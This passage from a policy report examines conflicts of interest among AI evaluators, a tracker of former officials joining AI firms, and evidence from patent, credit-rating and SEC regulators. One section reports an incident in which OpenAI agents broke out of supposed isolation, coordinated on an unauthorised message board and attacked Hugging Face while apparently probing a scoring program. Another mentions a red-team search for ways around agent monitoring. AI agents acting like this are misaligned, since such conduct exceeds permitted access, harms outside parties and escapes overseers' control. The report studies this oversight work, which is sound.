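The evaluators' main reply, which Barnes gave, is that nobody can judge a difficult safety argument without the relevant expertise. *Going pro* partly supports this. Its interviewees agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience in managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each. People can learn about the law and gain experience in managing risk outside AI companies. A team could therefore combine former lab researchers with colleagues from elsewhere, who could challenge assumptions that the researchers no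 longer notice.

Evaluators have also proposed restrictions on themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction. Staff from METR and Apollo were among the authors, although authorship did not imply that each person or organisation endorsed every claim. Miles Brundage, who led the work, and several of his co-authors used to advise OpenAI on policy. Another co-author, Dean Ball, joined OpenAI five months after the paper appeared. The proposal would not have applied to him because he was not an auditor, but the author list illustrates how many people such a rule might affect.

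A cooling-off period for researchers joining from labs would harm an organisation like METR, because a researcher who has just left a lab knows its current training methods and safeguards, and that knowledge goes out of date quickly. Barring the researcher only from assessments of their former employer would do less harm, because METR could still use their expertise on other labs in the meantime.

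Kalkar and colleagues suggest another approach from forensic science, where laboratories sometimes slip test cases into an examiner's ordinary work without identifying them. They propose it as a check of competence, but it could also detect favouritism. An oversight body could give evaluators the same safety report under different company names, or plant a serious flaw in some of the evidence. If former OpenAI employees missed more flaws under OpenAI's name than their colleagues did, that would be direct evidence of bias. Disguising a frontier model would be difficult, since experienced evaluators can often recognise one, but a written safety argument would be easier to anonymise.

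### The reviews of the attack on Hugging Face

The outside evaluators faced their most serious test so far after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. On 26 August OpenAI published a report on the attack, and METR and Redwood Research published separate reviews. Redwood is a Berkeley nonprofit known for its work on AI control, which UK AISI also studies.

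METR's review, *Brief independent investigation*, described a large containment failure at OpenAI. The company was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, which it had supposedly isolated from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

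These findings were embarrassing for OpenAI, which had believed its agents were isolated when hundreds of them were cooperating. METR published the numbers about six weeks after the attack, while it still wanted OpenAI's cooperation on future models. It did the work without payment, following its general rule for risk assessments.

OpenAI would have struggled to hide the basic facts, however. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, and OpenAI had admitted the agents' role by the time of the reviews. An independent review was in the company's interest as well as the public's, because few people would have accepted OpenAI's account alone. The reviews are therefore good evidence that METR and Redwood would report damaging facts about OpenAI, but weaker evidence of whether they would report facts that only they and OpenAI knew.

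METR lists the investigation as a partnership, and OpenAI owned the records of the agents' behaviour. This limits what any reviewer could establish, however independent. A reviewer can count the messages in the logs it receives, but may be unable to confirm that the logs are complete. Brundage and colleagues make this point with four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

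METR also investigated only what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. It did not examine who at OpenAI approved the experiment or whether anyone ignored a warning. Evaluators who specialise in models may be less equipped to answer questions about people, and asking such questions is more likely to damage a working relationship with the company.

The reviewers' outlook could have affected their conclusion about motive the most, because deciding what the agents wanted meant interpreting their reasoning, while a count of messages would be much the same whoever did it. Safety researchers have long predicted that AI agents will pursue a high score in ways their developers did not intend. METR's finding that these agents did so may be correct, but investigators from another background, such as computer crime, might have started with a different explanation, and it would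 have been useful to see whether they reached the same conclusion.

Having two reviewers reduced the risk that one organisation's ties would decide the outcome. Redwood also depended less on the labs than METR did. In a reply to a reader of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood wrote that losing its official relationships with AI developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Such a loss would be a much greater threat to METR, because most of its assessments are partnerships. But Redwood does have a tie to Anthropic, with which it carried out well-known research in 2024. That might make it stricter with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, than with Anthropic.

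The two reviewers had ties to each other, though. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* thanks Cotra, who works at METR, and Christiano for discussions of the subject. Greenblatt, for years one of Redwood's best-known researchers, was on METR's staff list by November. Such links are normal in a small field and do not suggest that either review was dishonest, but they make agreement between the two less reassuring than agreement between people with different training and different friends.

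Ties can also change quickly. Christiano, a former member of METR's board, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board two weeks after the reviews. There is no public evidence that he took part in METR's investigation. But a conflict declaration complete on 26 August could have been incomplete by 9 September, when METR was still assessing new models.

METR also had an interest in defending its earlier assessments of OpenAI. It had examined the company's internal agents in February and March 2026, and it published an assessment of the GPT-5.6 Sol model in June. If either assessment had underestimated the danger, a review of the July attack might have exposed the mistake. An evaluator that assesses the same company repeatedly has this conflict of interest even if its staff own no shares in the company and never worked there. A reviewer that had not assessed the company before would avoid the problem.

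### Evaluators inside the labs

Dario Amodei made Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators (see section 1) on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman matched it for OpenAI. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the evaluators would see models before release.

An outside tester usually gets access to a finished or nearly finished model, often with little time to examine it. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training, see how the company's own staff use it, and ask the engineers why they made a decision. The evaluator might also notice a test the company ran but never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of change as a near-term goal for the leading labs, with evaluators seeing more non-public information and relying less on company statements. They suggest showing some material on site to a few members of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement.

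METR had already tried something similar. In a project it published in March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks on Anthropic's internal systems looking for ways around the tools that monitor the company's AI agents. A short visit with a defined task gives the evaluator a clear goal, since an attack on the monitoring either succeeds or fails. It also leaves the evaluator less time to start thinking like an employee of the lab.

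On 18 September, six days after Amodei's promise, Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm. This avoids some of the problems of a small field, because most of Accenture's staff have never worked at a frontier lab or moved in the same circles as people who have. But Accenture does business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to sell AI services to other firms and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's models. A damaging evaluation could hurt a product that Accenture helps to sell. METR has closer personal ties to the labs than Accenture does, but stricter rules about their money.

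The promises soon led to a dispute over what embedded reviewers could make public. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Reuters report of 13 October on the dispute and regard the tension as a threat to the evaluations' independence. Two days later, Anthropic issued an update on its plans, promising "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks". Kalkar and colleagues consider this vague, and its effect depends largely on who decides how much access is enough.

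An embedded evaluator will learn how to break a model's safeguards and how the company trains it, and publishing either could help criminals or competitors. But a company that can call anything confidential can also suppress a finding that would delay a profitable release. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and an oversight body, and giving the public a statement of what the evaluators examined, what they concluded and what limited their work. Under their proposal, the company could dispute a finding, but any unresolved disagreement would stay on the record. Evaluators could also conclude that they had too little evidence to judge, so that a company could not pass by withholding information.

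The right to state publicly that access was inadequate would be particularly useful to an evaluator working inside a lab. An evaluator whom the company has kept out of an important meeting may have no finding to publish, but could still report the lack of access without revealing any secrets. That would give the company a reason to grant access.

A long stay inside a lab may give an evaluator the same ties as a change of employer. An evaluator who spends a year there eats with the staff, depends on them for explanations and sees how hard they work. When a deadline approaches, the evaluator will know the people whose launch a critical report would spoil. Irving's account of his "AI lab blinders", in section 4, suggests that even thoughtful researchers absorb a lab's sense of what matters. He noticed this only after working somewhere else, whereas an embedded evaluator is still inside the lab.

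The lab also has many months to judge the evaluator as a possible recruit. It can see who is clever and who is pleasant to work with, and the evaluator can see what the lab's employees earn. This can affect behaviour even if no one mentions a job. An evaluator who wanted one might try to impress the lab by finding subtle flaws, as the human-capital theory in section 1 predicts, or by not objecting strongly to them.

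Rules triggered by a change of employer do not cover these ties, because an embedded evaluator keeps the same employer. A cooling-off period could still discourage a lab from hiring the people embedded in it. Rotating evaluators would address the friendships. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at power plants, normally limits an inspector's time at one site to seven years to protect objectivity. AI evaluators would probably need a much shorter limit, since a lab can release several generations of models in a year, but each new evaluator would need time to learn the company's systems.

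The evaluator's employer could also split the work between two teams. One would stay inside the lab to gather evidence and ask questions, and the other would judge that evidence without any contact with the lab's staff. The first team would still choose what to pass on. A small nonprofit might not have enough experts for two teams, and both teams would need clearance to see the lab's secrets. A company as large as Accenture could arrange this more easily, but both teams would work for a commercial partner of Anthropic.

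## Counting the moves: the Revolving Door Project's tracker

In August 2026 the Revolving Door Project, a progressive American watchdog that scrutinises government appointees, began listing former Biden administration officials who had joined the AI industry. Its tracker, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), had more than 100 names within a week. It usefully records where senior officials went, but it does not show how many of them had tested AI models or how many of their colleagues chose other careers.

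### Whom the tracker includes

The tracker covers people who held a senior post in the executive branch under President Biden and now work for an AI company or sit on its board. The project's researchers judged seniority by job titles and the scope of each person's work. They found people through targeted searches and checked their careers against professional biographies and government records.

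The tracker includes a company if its business depends significantly on AI, not if it only uses AI products. This covers AI developers, chip makers and the technology giants that run the largest data centres. It also covers lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients, start-ups, holding companies, and funds with prominent investments in AI start-ups. A former official who joins one of these consultancies therefore counts the same as one who joins OpenAI.

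The first version of the Revolving Door Project's tracker, published on 3 August, listed 98 people and included venture capital firms but not other investment firms. By 10 August the group had added other investment firms and the total had passed 100, but it did not say how many of the new names came from the wider definition. Someone who changed jobs in 2025 can also appear on the list for the first time in late 2026, so growth in the total does not show that more officials are leaving for AI companies.

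### What the group found

The group broke down the largest employers in a newsletter, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026).

| Company | Former Biden officials | Where in government they had worked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 | Commerce, Defense, Justice, Treasury, White House and others |
| Anthropic | 14 | Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security, State, White House |
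| Meta | 9 | State, White House |
| Palantir | 3 in the heading, 2 in the text | Defense, Homeland Security |

In the newsletter's entry on Palantir, a data company with large government contracts, the heading gives a count of three people, but the text describes only two, Thomas Puppi and Jared Lang. The group may have left out a third person or miscounted. The difference hardly affects the total of more than 100, but it changes Palantir's figure by a third.

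Even with the higher figure for Palantir, the four companies account for 48 people, fewer than half of the total. Many of the people the newsletter names took jobs in policy or working with government customers. Katrina Mulligan, a former defence official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer, who set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security, leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies.

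David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar at the time, wrote that Biden's AI staff had gone to Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, reported that his post had drawn nearly 60 million views. The Revolving Door Project's tracker gives some context for his claim, because by its count OpenAI had hired eight more former Biden officials than Anthropic. But the tracker covers officials of every kind, not just AI staff, so it cannot show which company hired more of the people Sacks meant.

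The number of former officials a company hires is also a poor guide to its political effort. Anthropic had hired fewer of Biden's officials than OpenAI, but according to the newsletter, it spent about $5.1 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, including payments to outside firms, while OpenAI spent about $2.9 million.

### The group's aim

The group is campaigning to keep these people out of senior posts in the next Democratic administration, especially those in AI policy and procurement. Its tracker covers only Biden's officials because they are the most likely candidates for such posts. The group's greatest fear is that they will move from the companies back into government, which has not happened yet.

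The Revolving Door Project has an advocacy aim, but anyone can check the names in its tracker against public profiles, and the group invites corrections. The aim may still affect how it decides borderline cases, such as whether a consultancy depends on AI enough to count. A critic could use the same records, count only OpenAI and Anthropic, and report 36 people instead of more than 100.

The group concedes that Trump's cuts may have pushed out some officials who wanted to stay in government, but argues that the private sector offers plenty of jobs that involve neither AI nor government relations. That argument is fair for a former diplomat who now works on public policy at Meta, but weaker for someone who tests frontier models, because few employers other than the labs need that skill.

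### What the total leaves out

The tracker only follows people who move from government to industry. The Revolving Door Project covers some moves the other way in a separate list, *AI Villains And The Trump Administration*. That list includes Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz who now runs the federal personnel office, as Common Dreams reported. But the group chose the people on it because it holds them responsible for the administration's AI policy, whether or not they came from industry, so comparing the two totals would not show whether more people are entering government or leaving it.

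The tracker covers only one administration, so it leaves out people with similar careers. In September 2026 OpenAI put Jessica Schumer in charge of policy in the Northeast, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). She was formerly chief of staff of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and had since worked for Amazon. Jay Carney, Obama's press secretary, also went to Amazon and now handles policy and communications for an investment firm. The Revolving Door Project profiled him separately, in Clarke's *Elites Influencing Democrats on AI Policy* (2026).

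The restriction can also make a company look more partisan than it is. Besides recruiting 14 former Biden officials, Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, an official from Trump's first term (see section 2), to its board. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* adds that the company employs lobbying firms with ties to each party.

The tracker doesn't include the total number of people who could have made the move. The group searched for officials who had joined AI companies and did not count those who had gone to universities, law firms or other industries. A president fills roughly 4,000 political posts. If that many senior officials had left, 100 would be 2.5% of them, compared with 10% if only 1,000 had left. Neither percentage would mean much without a comparison, such as the share who joined banks or the share of an earlier administration's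 officials who joined technology companies.

The tracker's most important limit for AI testing is that it mixes staff of safety bodies with everyone else. Its rules would cover Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the US AI Safety Institute before she joined Anthropic. They also cover Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz, who worked on subsidies for chip factories before they joined OpenAI. Sorting people by agency would not separate the two groups, because NIST housed both the chip programme and the institute. An analyst would have to find out what each person did there.

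### Dean Ball's move to OpenAI

The tracker leaves out Dean Ball because he went from the Trump White House to OpenAI. He was a senior policy adviser on AI at the White House science office from April to August 2025. The Revolving Door Project's separate profile of him calls him the primary author of the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for deregulation and faster construction of data centres. The plan also told NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to drop references to diversity and climate change. Ball helped write instructions for the agency that tests models, though he did not test them himself.

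At OpenAI he leads Strategic Futures, a new team that works on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company would benefit from having Ball test its thinking, even though they would not always agree.

Ball's case shows how hard it is to judge seniority from a title. His was "senior policy adviser", but three administration officials told the New York Post that he had exaggerated his part in the Action Plan, as SmarterX reported. They described him as a junior to mid-level analyst whose colleagues regularly ignored his ideas. The officials were attacking him after a public disagreement, so they had reason to belittle him, just as the Revolving Door Project had reason to stress his importance.

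The dispute also shows that hiring a former official does not necessarily bring a company influence. In July a senior Pentagon official criticised Ball's views on regulation, and Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) suggested that the hire might complicate OpenAI's relations with the administration. A count would not distinguish him from a recruit whose former colleagues were eager to help.

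There is little reason to think the prospect of a job at OpenAI changed Ball's views. In 2024, before he entered government, he strongly opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of large models test them for safety. OpenAI opposed it too. The company may have hired someone who already agreed with it on regulation.

The Revolving Door Project's profile also lists Ball as an adviser to METR, a tie that matters more for model testing. If that is still true, he holds positions at both a lab and an evaluation nonprofit. The profile also lists Sophia Brown-Heidenreich, a former colleague of his at the Foundation for American Innovation, as a senior adviser at CAISI. There is no public evidence that either connection has affected an evaluation, but a study of evaluators' independence would need to record both.

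### Ben Buchanan's loan to the White House

Ben Buchanan entered the Biden White House on loan from Georgetown University, where he ran a project on AI and cybersecurity at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had joined the White House in March 2021 and brought him in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the staff-loan law described in section 3. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it each month.

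The criticism concerns the money behind CSET. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave the think tank $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. At the White House, Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. In a 2024 complaint to federal agencies, Senator Ted Cruz named Moskovitz and said that borrowed experts might be shaping AI policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people".

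Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He said Congress had passed the law to bring academics with technical knowledge into government, and that Trump had also used it to hire AI experts.

The link between Buchanan's work and Anthropic's interests is weak, running from the company to an investor, to a foundation, and then to a think tank whose employee was on loan. The main chip controls date from October 2022, before Anthropic had released a product. No public evidence shows that Moskovitz or Anthropic asked Buchanan for anything, and the Washington Examiner itself noted that donors often support people who already agree with them.

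Cruz still identified a gap in the rules. Section 208 would have kept Buchanan out of matters that affected Georgetown's finances, but it does not cover the investments of a donor to his think tank. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

Many counts would miss a loan like Buchanan's, because he was entering government rather than leaving it and came from a university, not an AI company. A database that records changes of employer might show no move, because Georgetown remained his employer throughout.

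### Better measures

A count that could help outsiders judge an evaluator's independence would start with everyone who works or has worked there. Four measures would be more informative than a total:

- **The share of current staff who came from labs** shows how much recent lab experience the evaluator has and how many people may feel loyal to a former employer.
- **The share of leavers who go to labs** shows how realistic the hope of a lab job is for those who stay.
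- **The time between posts** shows how many moves a cooling-off period would have delayed.
- **Whether a leaver had worked on the new employer's models** separates someone who tested Anthropic's models and joined Anthropic from someone who never dealt with it.

A hypothetical evaluator has 40 staff, 12 of whom came from labs. Over two years, five people leave, and three of them join labs after gaps of 0, 2 and 14 months. One of the three had tested their new employer's models.

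| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Current staff from labs | 12 ÷ 40 | 30% |
| Leavers who went to labs | 3 ÷ 5 | 60% |
| Typical time between posts | Median of 0, 2 and 14 months | 2 months |
| Lab recruits who had tested their new employer's models | 1 ÷ 3 | 33% |

The 60% sounds alarming, but it rests on five people. If one of the three had chosen a university instead, it would be 40%. A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty a small number leaves about the evaluator's underlying pattern. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives 17% to 103% here, and no share can exceed 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With a share *p* among *n* people, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

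(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 5, the limits are about 23% and 88%, so people who leave the evaluator might seldom join a lab or might nearly always do so. If 30 of 50 leavers had joined labs, the share would be the same but the interval would shrink to about 46% to 72%. Both intervals assume that people decide independently. If a lab recruits a whole team, or a new government drives out several testers at once, the uncertainty from five departures is even greater.

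The 30% needs a definition, because "from a lab" could mean that someone's last job was at a lab or that they once spent a summer there. It doesn't need an interval if it describes only the current staff and the analyst knows everyone's history. The figure for leavers also depends on how a move is defined. Ball worked at a think tank between the White House and OpenAI, so a count of direct moves would miss him, while a count of everyone who joins a lab within two years of leaving would include him.

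The start and end dates of each job matter too. *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode by Rozenshtein and Ball (2025), described Ball as a former adviser on 14 August 2025. He started at OpenAI in July 2026, about 11 months later, so a one-year cooling-off period would have delayed him slightly. But Dina's *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (2026) reported the hire on 19 June, so the job talks must have begun earlier. The date of the first conversation about a job matters most for the implicit bribe described in section 1, but outsiders seldom know it.

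None of these measures shows that anyone's judgement changed. Researchers have to compare decisions to detect such a change, as section 7 explains for patents, finance and medicines.

### Errors in career data

Most outsiders would have to build these measures from LinkedIn profiles and staff pages, which have different weaknesses. People write their own LinkedIn profiles, so they may leave out a short job, inflate a title or forget to update the page after a move. Someone who works at UK AISI may list only "UK government" or the parent department, and some testers who do secret work may have no profile.

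Staff pages usually list only current staff. An analyst could use them to calculate the share of current staff who came from labs, but not the share of leavers who went to labs. Comparing archived copies of a page would recover some of the missing names, but not those of people who arrived and left between two copies or whom the organisation never listed.

Official totals can also be out of date. One page of UK AISI's website lists "over 30 technical staff", while the home page lists more than 100. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the institute at roughly 100 employees, apparently including non-technical staff. If an analyst had identified 12 former lab employees there, they would make up at most 40% of the technical staff by the older figure and at most 12% by the newer one.

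Missing job histories can change the result even when the staff total is right. Suppose five of the invented evaluator's 40 staff have no public record of earlier jobs, and the analyst has counted them as coming from outside the labs. If all five had worked at labs, the share from labs would be 42.5% instead of 30%, so the honest course is to report the range.

These errors may be systematic. A researcher who hopes to join a lab has good reason to keep a detailed profile, and one who fears political trouble over a past employer may delete that entry. Since Collin Burns's removal, some government testers may prefer not to publicize their past work at a lab. An analyst might therefore undercount the ties that outsiders most want to know about.

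### Counts of the people who test models

No one appears to have published what share of staff at CAISI, UK AISI or any evaluation nonprofit came from AI labs, or what share of leavers go to one. UK AISI says its technical staff have experience at industry, academic and nonprofit labs, but gives no breakdown. The Associated Press reported that CAISI had "experienced departures", but didn't say how many.

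*Pathways to AGI* (2026) is the nearest thing to a map of the field. It connects about 60 prominent people to about 40 organisations involved in developing large language models. It describes the network as small and dense, and treats people's moves between organisations as one way that knowledge spreads. But some of the connections are investments or research collaborations rather than jobs. The paper also concentrates on leaders, whose moves are public, so it cannot show what happens to ordinary testers.

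Larger studies of AI careers are possible. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) measured how researchers moved between universities and industry, and described itself as the first comprehensive analysis of these moves. Academic papers usually list each author's employer, so publication dates show roughly when researchers changed jobs. Government testers are harder to track this way because much of their work stays secret or appears under the institute's name.

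The testing bodies could produce better figures from their own personnel records, which also show who tested which company's models. But if only one person left last year, reporting that one leaver joined a lab whose models they had tested would identify that person to everyone in the field. Publishing combined totals for three or five years would better protect individuals' privacy and make the percentages less erratic.

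## What studies of patent, financial and drug regulators found

To show that a job prospect changed an official's judgement, researchers need records of the official's decisions and next job, and some idea of what a disinterested person would have decided. Little of this evidence exists for AI evaluation, but much more exists for patent offices, credit rating agencies and financial regulators. Economists have used these bodies' records to test the competing predictions from section 1, that people who later join industry are lenient with likely employers or that they are strict to show their skill. The studies support both predictions, in some cases for the same people.

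### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave within a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors. In 2024 an examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney could earn up to $160,000. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

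The patent office sends each application to a small group of examiners who specialise in its technology. Within that group, the choice of examiner is close to random, so examiners can't favour a firm by picking its easiest applications. Examiners have a lot of discretion because busy supervisors approve most decisions with little scrutiny. The office's letters name both the examiner and the law firm, so each knows who the other is.

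The comparison works as follows:

1. Record whether each application ended in a patent (63% did) or the applicant gave up.
2. Mark the applications where the law firm later hired the examiner.
3. Compare each examiner's decisions on the future employer's applications with the same examiner's decisions on other firms' applications. This allows for some examiners being more generous than others.
4. Compare them with other examiners' decisions on the same firm's applications. This allows for some firms filing better applications than others.
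5. Treat what remains as special to that examiner and that firm.

Suppose an examiner approves 73% of applications from the firm that later hires her and 62% of those from another firm, a gap of 11 percentage points. Her colleagues approve 66% and 63% from the same two firms, a gap of 3 points. Her future employer therefore seems to get an extra 8 points from her. The study makes this comparison for all examiners and firms at once with a regression:

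Grant = examiner effect + firm effect + year effect + *β* × (firm later hires examiner) + error

"Grant" is 1 if the application succeeded and 0 if not, and *β* is the extra chance of success when the examiner later works for the applicant. Tabakovic and Wollmann estimated *β* at 8.45 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4 to 13.5. Versions with fewer controls gave estimates of up to 11.9 points. In relative terms, examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them.

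Three further tests make it less likely that this extra generosity was innocent, with examiners approving more of a firm's work because they admired it and later applying for jobs there.

Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at how patent examiners treated other firms near the one that later hired them, since people who take a job in one place have probably considered others nearby. Examiners' grant rates were 5.0 percentage points higher for firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer and 2.3 points higher for firms elsewhere in the same city.

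Examiners' extra generosity towards future employers averaged 7.4 points when private-sector job growth was weak and 16 points when it was strong. Admiration for a firm is unlikely to explain this difference, because it should not depend on the national economy as the chance of a job there does.

The last test used the location of examiners' colleges, because people often take jobs near where they studied and examiners had chosen their colleges before they joined the patent office. Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old colleges, but examiners who stayed did not.

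The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often, and researchers commonly use citations as a rough measure of quality. The extra patents were also broader. Examiners normally make an applicant add about 65 words to the shortest independent claim, which tends to narrow what the patent covers. An examiner's future employers had to add about 12 to 14 fewer words, although errors in the claim text make this result less reliable.

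The study's main weakness is that it uses the jobs examiners later took to infer which jobs they had hoped for. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) argues that an official's behaviour may have attracted the job offer, rather than the hope of an offer changing the behaviour. Firms might hire examiners whose generosity to them had nothing to do with wanting a job. In that case the public would still get worse patents, but a rule that discouraged job-seeking might not change examiners' decisions. Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that an examiner may avoid annoying someone from whom she will soon want a favour, and do not claim that anyone made a corrupt bargain.

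Tabakovic and Wollmann also found that patents granted by examiners who later left received roughly 6% to 9% more citations overall than patents granted by their colleagues. Those who left may have been better examiners in general who lowered their standards for the firms they hoped to join. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore do not recommend a cooling-off period, which could deter talented recruits and remove a reason to work hard.

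### Credit analysts and their future employers

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Several agencies often rate the same company, so researchers can compare their ratings. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) used such comparisons to study analysts who left to work for companies they had rated.

Suppose two agencies have given a company the same rating for years. Then one agency raises its rating by one step shortly before its analyst leaves to join the company, while the other agency leaves its rating unchanged. If the company had become safer, both agencies should have noticed. If one agency had always been more generous, the ratings would have differed earlier. The timing suggests that the analyst's plans influenced the higher rating.

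Cornaggia and colleagues found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before they moved, but not those of other companies they rated. The inflation was modest. Tabakovic and Wollmann put it at roughly 10% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary.

The weakness of this design is that the second agency may know less about the company. An analyst close enough to a company to be hired by it might have learned something good that the other agency missed. If so, the analyst's ratings should have become a better guide to the company's finances, but Cornaggia and colleagues checked them against market measures of credit quality and found that they became less informative.

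In *The job rating game*, Kempf (2020) found a mostly opposite pattern among analysts who rated securitised debt, which is made up of loans that banks bundle and sell to investors. The banks that arranged these deals were more likely to hire accurate analysts. Analysts also became more accurate when their chances of a bank job rose. The human-capital theory predicts this, since a bank can check an analyst's past ratings against what happened to the debt.

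The one exception was analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities, which began to decline in quality just before the analysts left, according to ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. This result is less certain than Kempf's main finding because analysts issue far fewer ratings in their final year than over a career, but it is consistent with what Cornaggia and colleagues found about when leniency appears. The hope of a bank job may make analysts more careful for years, until a particular bank becomes the likely employer.

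### Lawyers at the securities regulator

The best-known evidence that staff movement makes regulators stricter concerns the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Its trial lawyers take companies to court and often leave for law firms that defend such companies. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58% still worked for the SEC, 31% had joined private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere.

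The study used three measures of toughness: how much money the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally. It didn't count wins, because 93% of the cases ended in settlements and a settlement can be tough or lenient.

Lawyers who later joined private firms obtained more money than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but their cases were about as likely to involve criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The results were clearest for lawyers who joined firms specialising in defence against the SEC. Those who joined a firm more specialised than three-quarters of the sample obtained 28% higher damages than those who joined a firm of middling specialisation. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges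 against the chief executive. If specialist firms had been rewarding favours, the lawyers they hired should have been the most lenient.

These lawyers may have been more able, rather than trying harder to impress anyone. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education, experience and each lawyer's likelihood of leaving, and still found the same pattern. They also argue the explanation matters little for policy, because the SEC got tougher results from these lawyers either way.

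The study also found some signs of favours. SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms were milder on some measures if they had worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if they joined firms with many former SEC staff. Such firms may care more about contacts.

A more serious weakness is that the study covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to help a company would do best to persuade colleagues not to charge it, and the SEC does not publish a list of those it investigated but did not charge. deHaan and colleagues tried to get around this by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC would have found hard to drop. If lawyers had been helping companies avoid charges, some of that leniency might have shown up in the charges they chose in these cases, but it did not.

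Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, examined how that study measured job incentives and regulatory oversight, both of which are difficult to measure. Larger damages may reflect a larger fraud rather than a tougher lawyer, and the specialisation of a lawyer's eventual employer is only a rough guide to what the lawyer hoped for years earlier. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still considered the research on SEC staff movement inconclusive.

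deHaan and colleagues also looked at lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms, which few of these studies do. They found no systematic difference between these lawyers' results and other lawyers' results, but they had only 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case. This is some reassurance about hiring from industry, although a lawyer who has left a defence firm does not usually own shares in the companies it defended.

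### Banks, their regulators and former officials as executives

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) examined when regulators leave for banks. When enforcement is strict, fewer should leave if banks hire regulators to reward leniency, but more should leave if banks hire them for their knowledge of the rules, which is worth more at such times.

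One study collected 34,064 online career histories of people who had worked for American banking regulators and compared their job moves with serious enforcement actions in each state and year. When enforcement was intense, more people left for the private sector, but the number joining the regulators rose much more. The pattern held when comparing states within the same year, so national booms and crises do not explain it.

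The study suggests that banks value regulators' knowledge, but it doesn't compare how different regulators treated a future employer, so the strict regulators might all have stayed while the milder ones left. Lucca and colleagues call the evidence naive to some extent and say it can't rule out distortions in individual decisions.

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, by Shive and Forster, examines what happens after American financial firms hire former regulators. It covers executives and directors between 2001 and 2015. The study found that 31% of 994 listed financial firms had at least one former financial regulator on the board or in senior management, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*.

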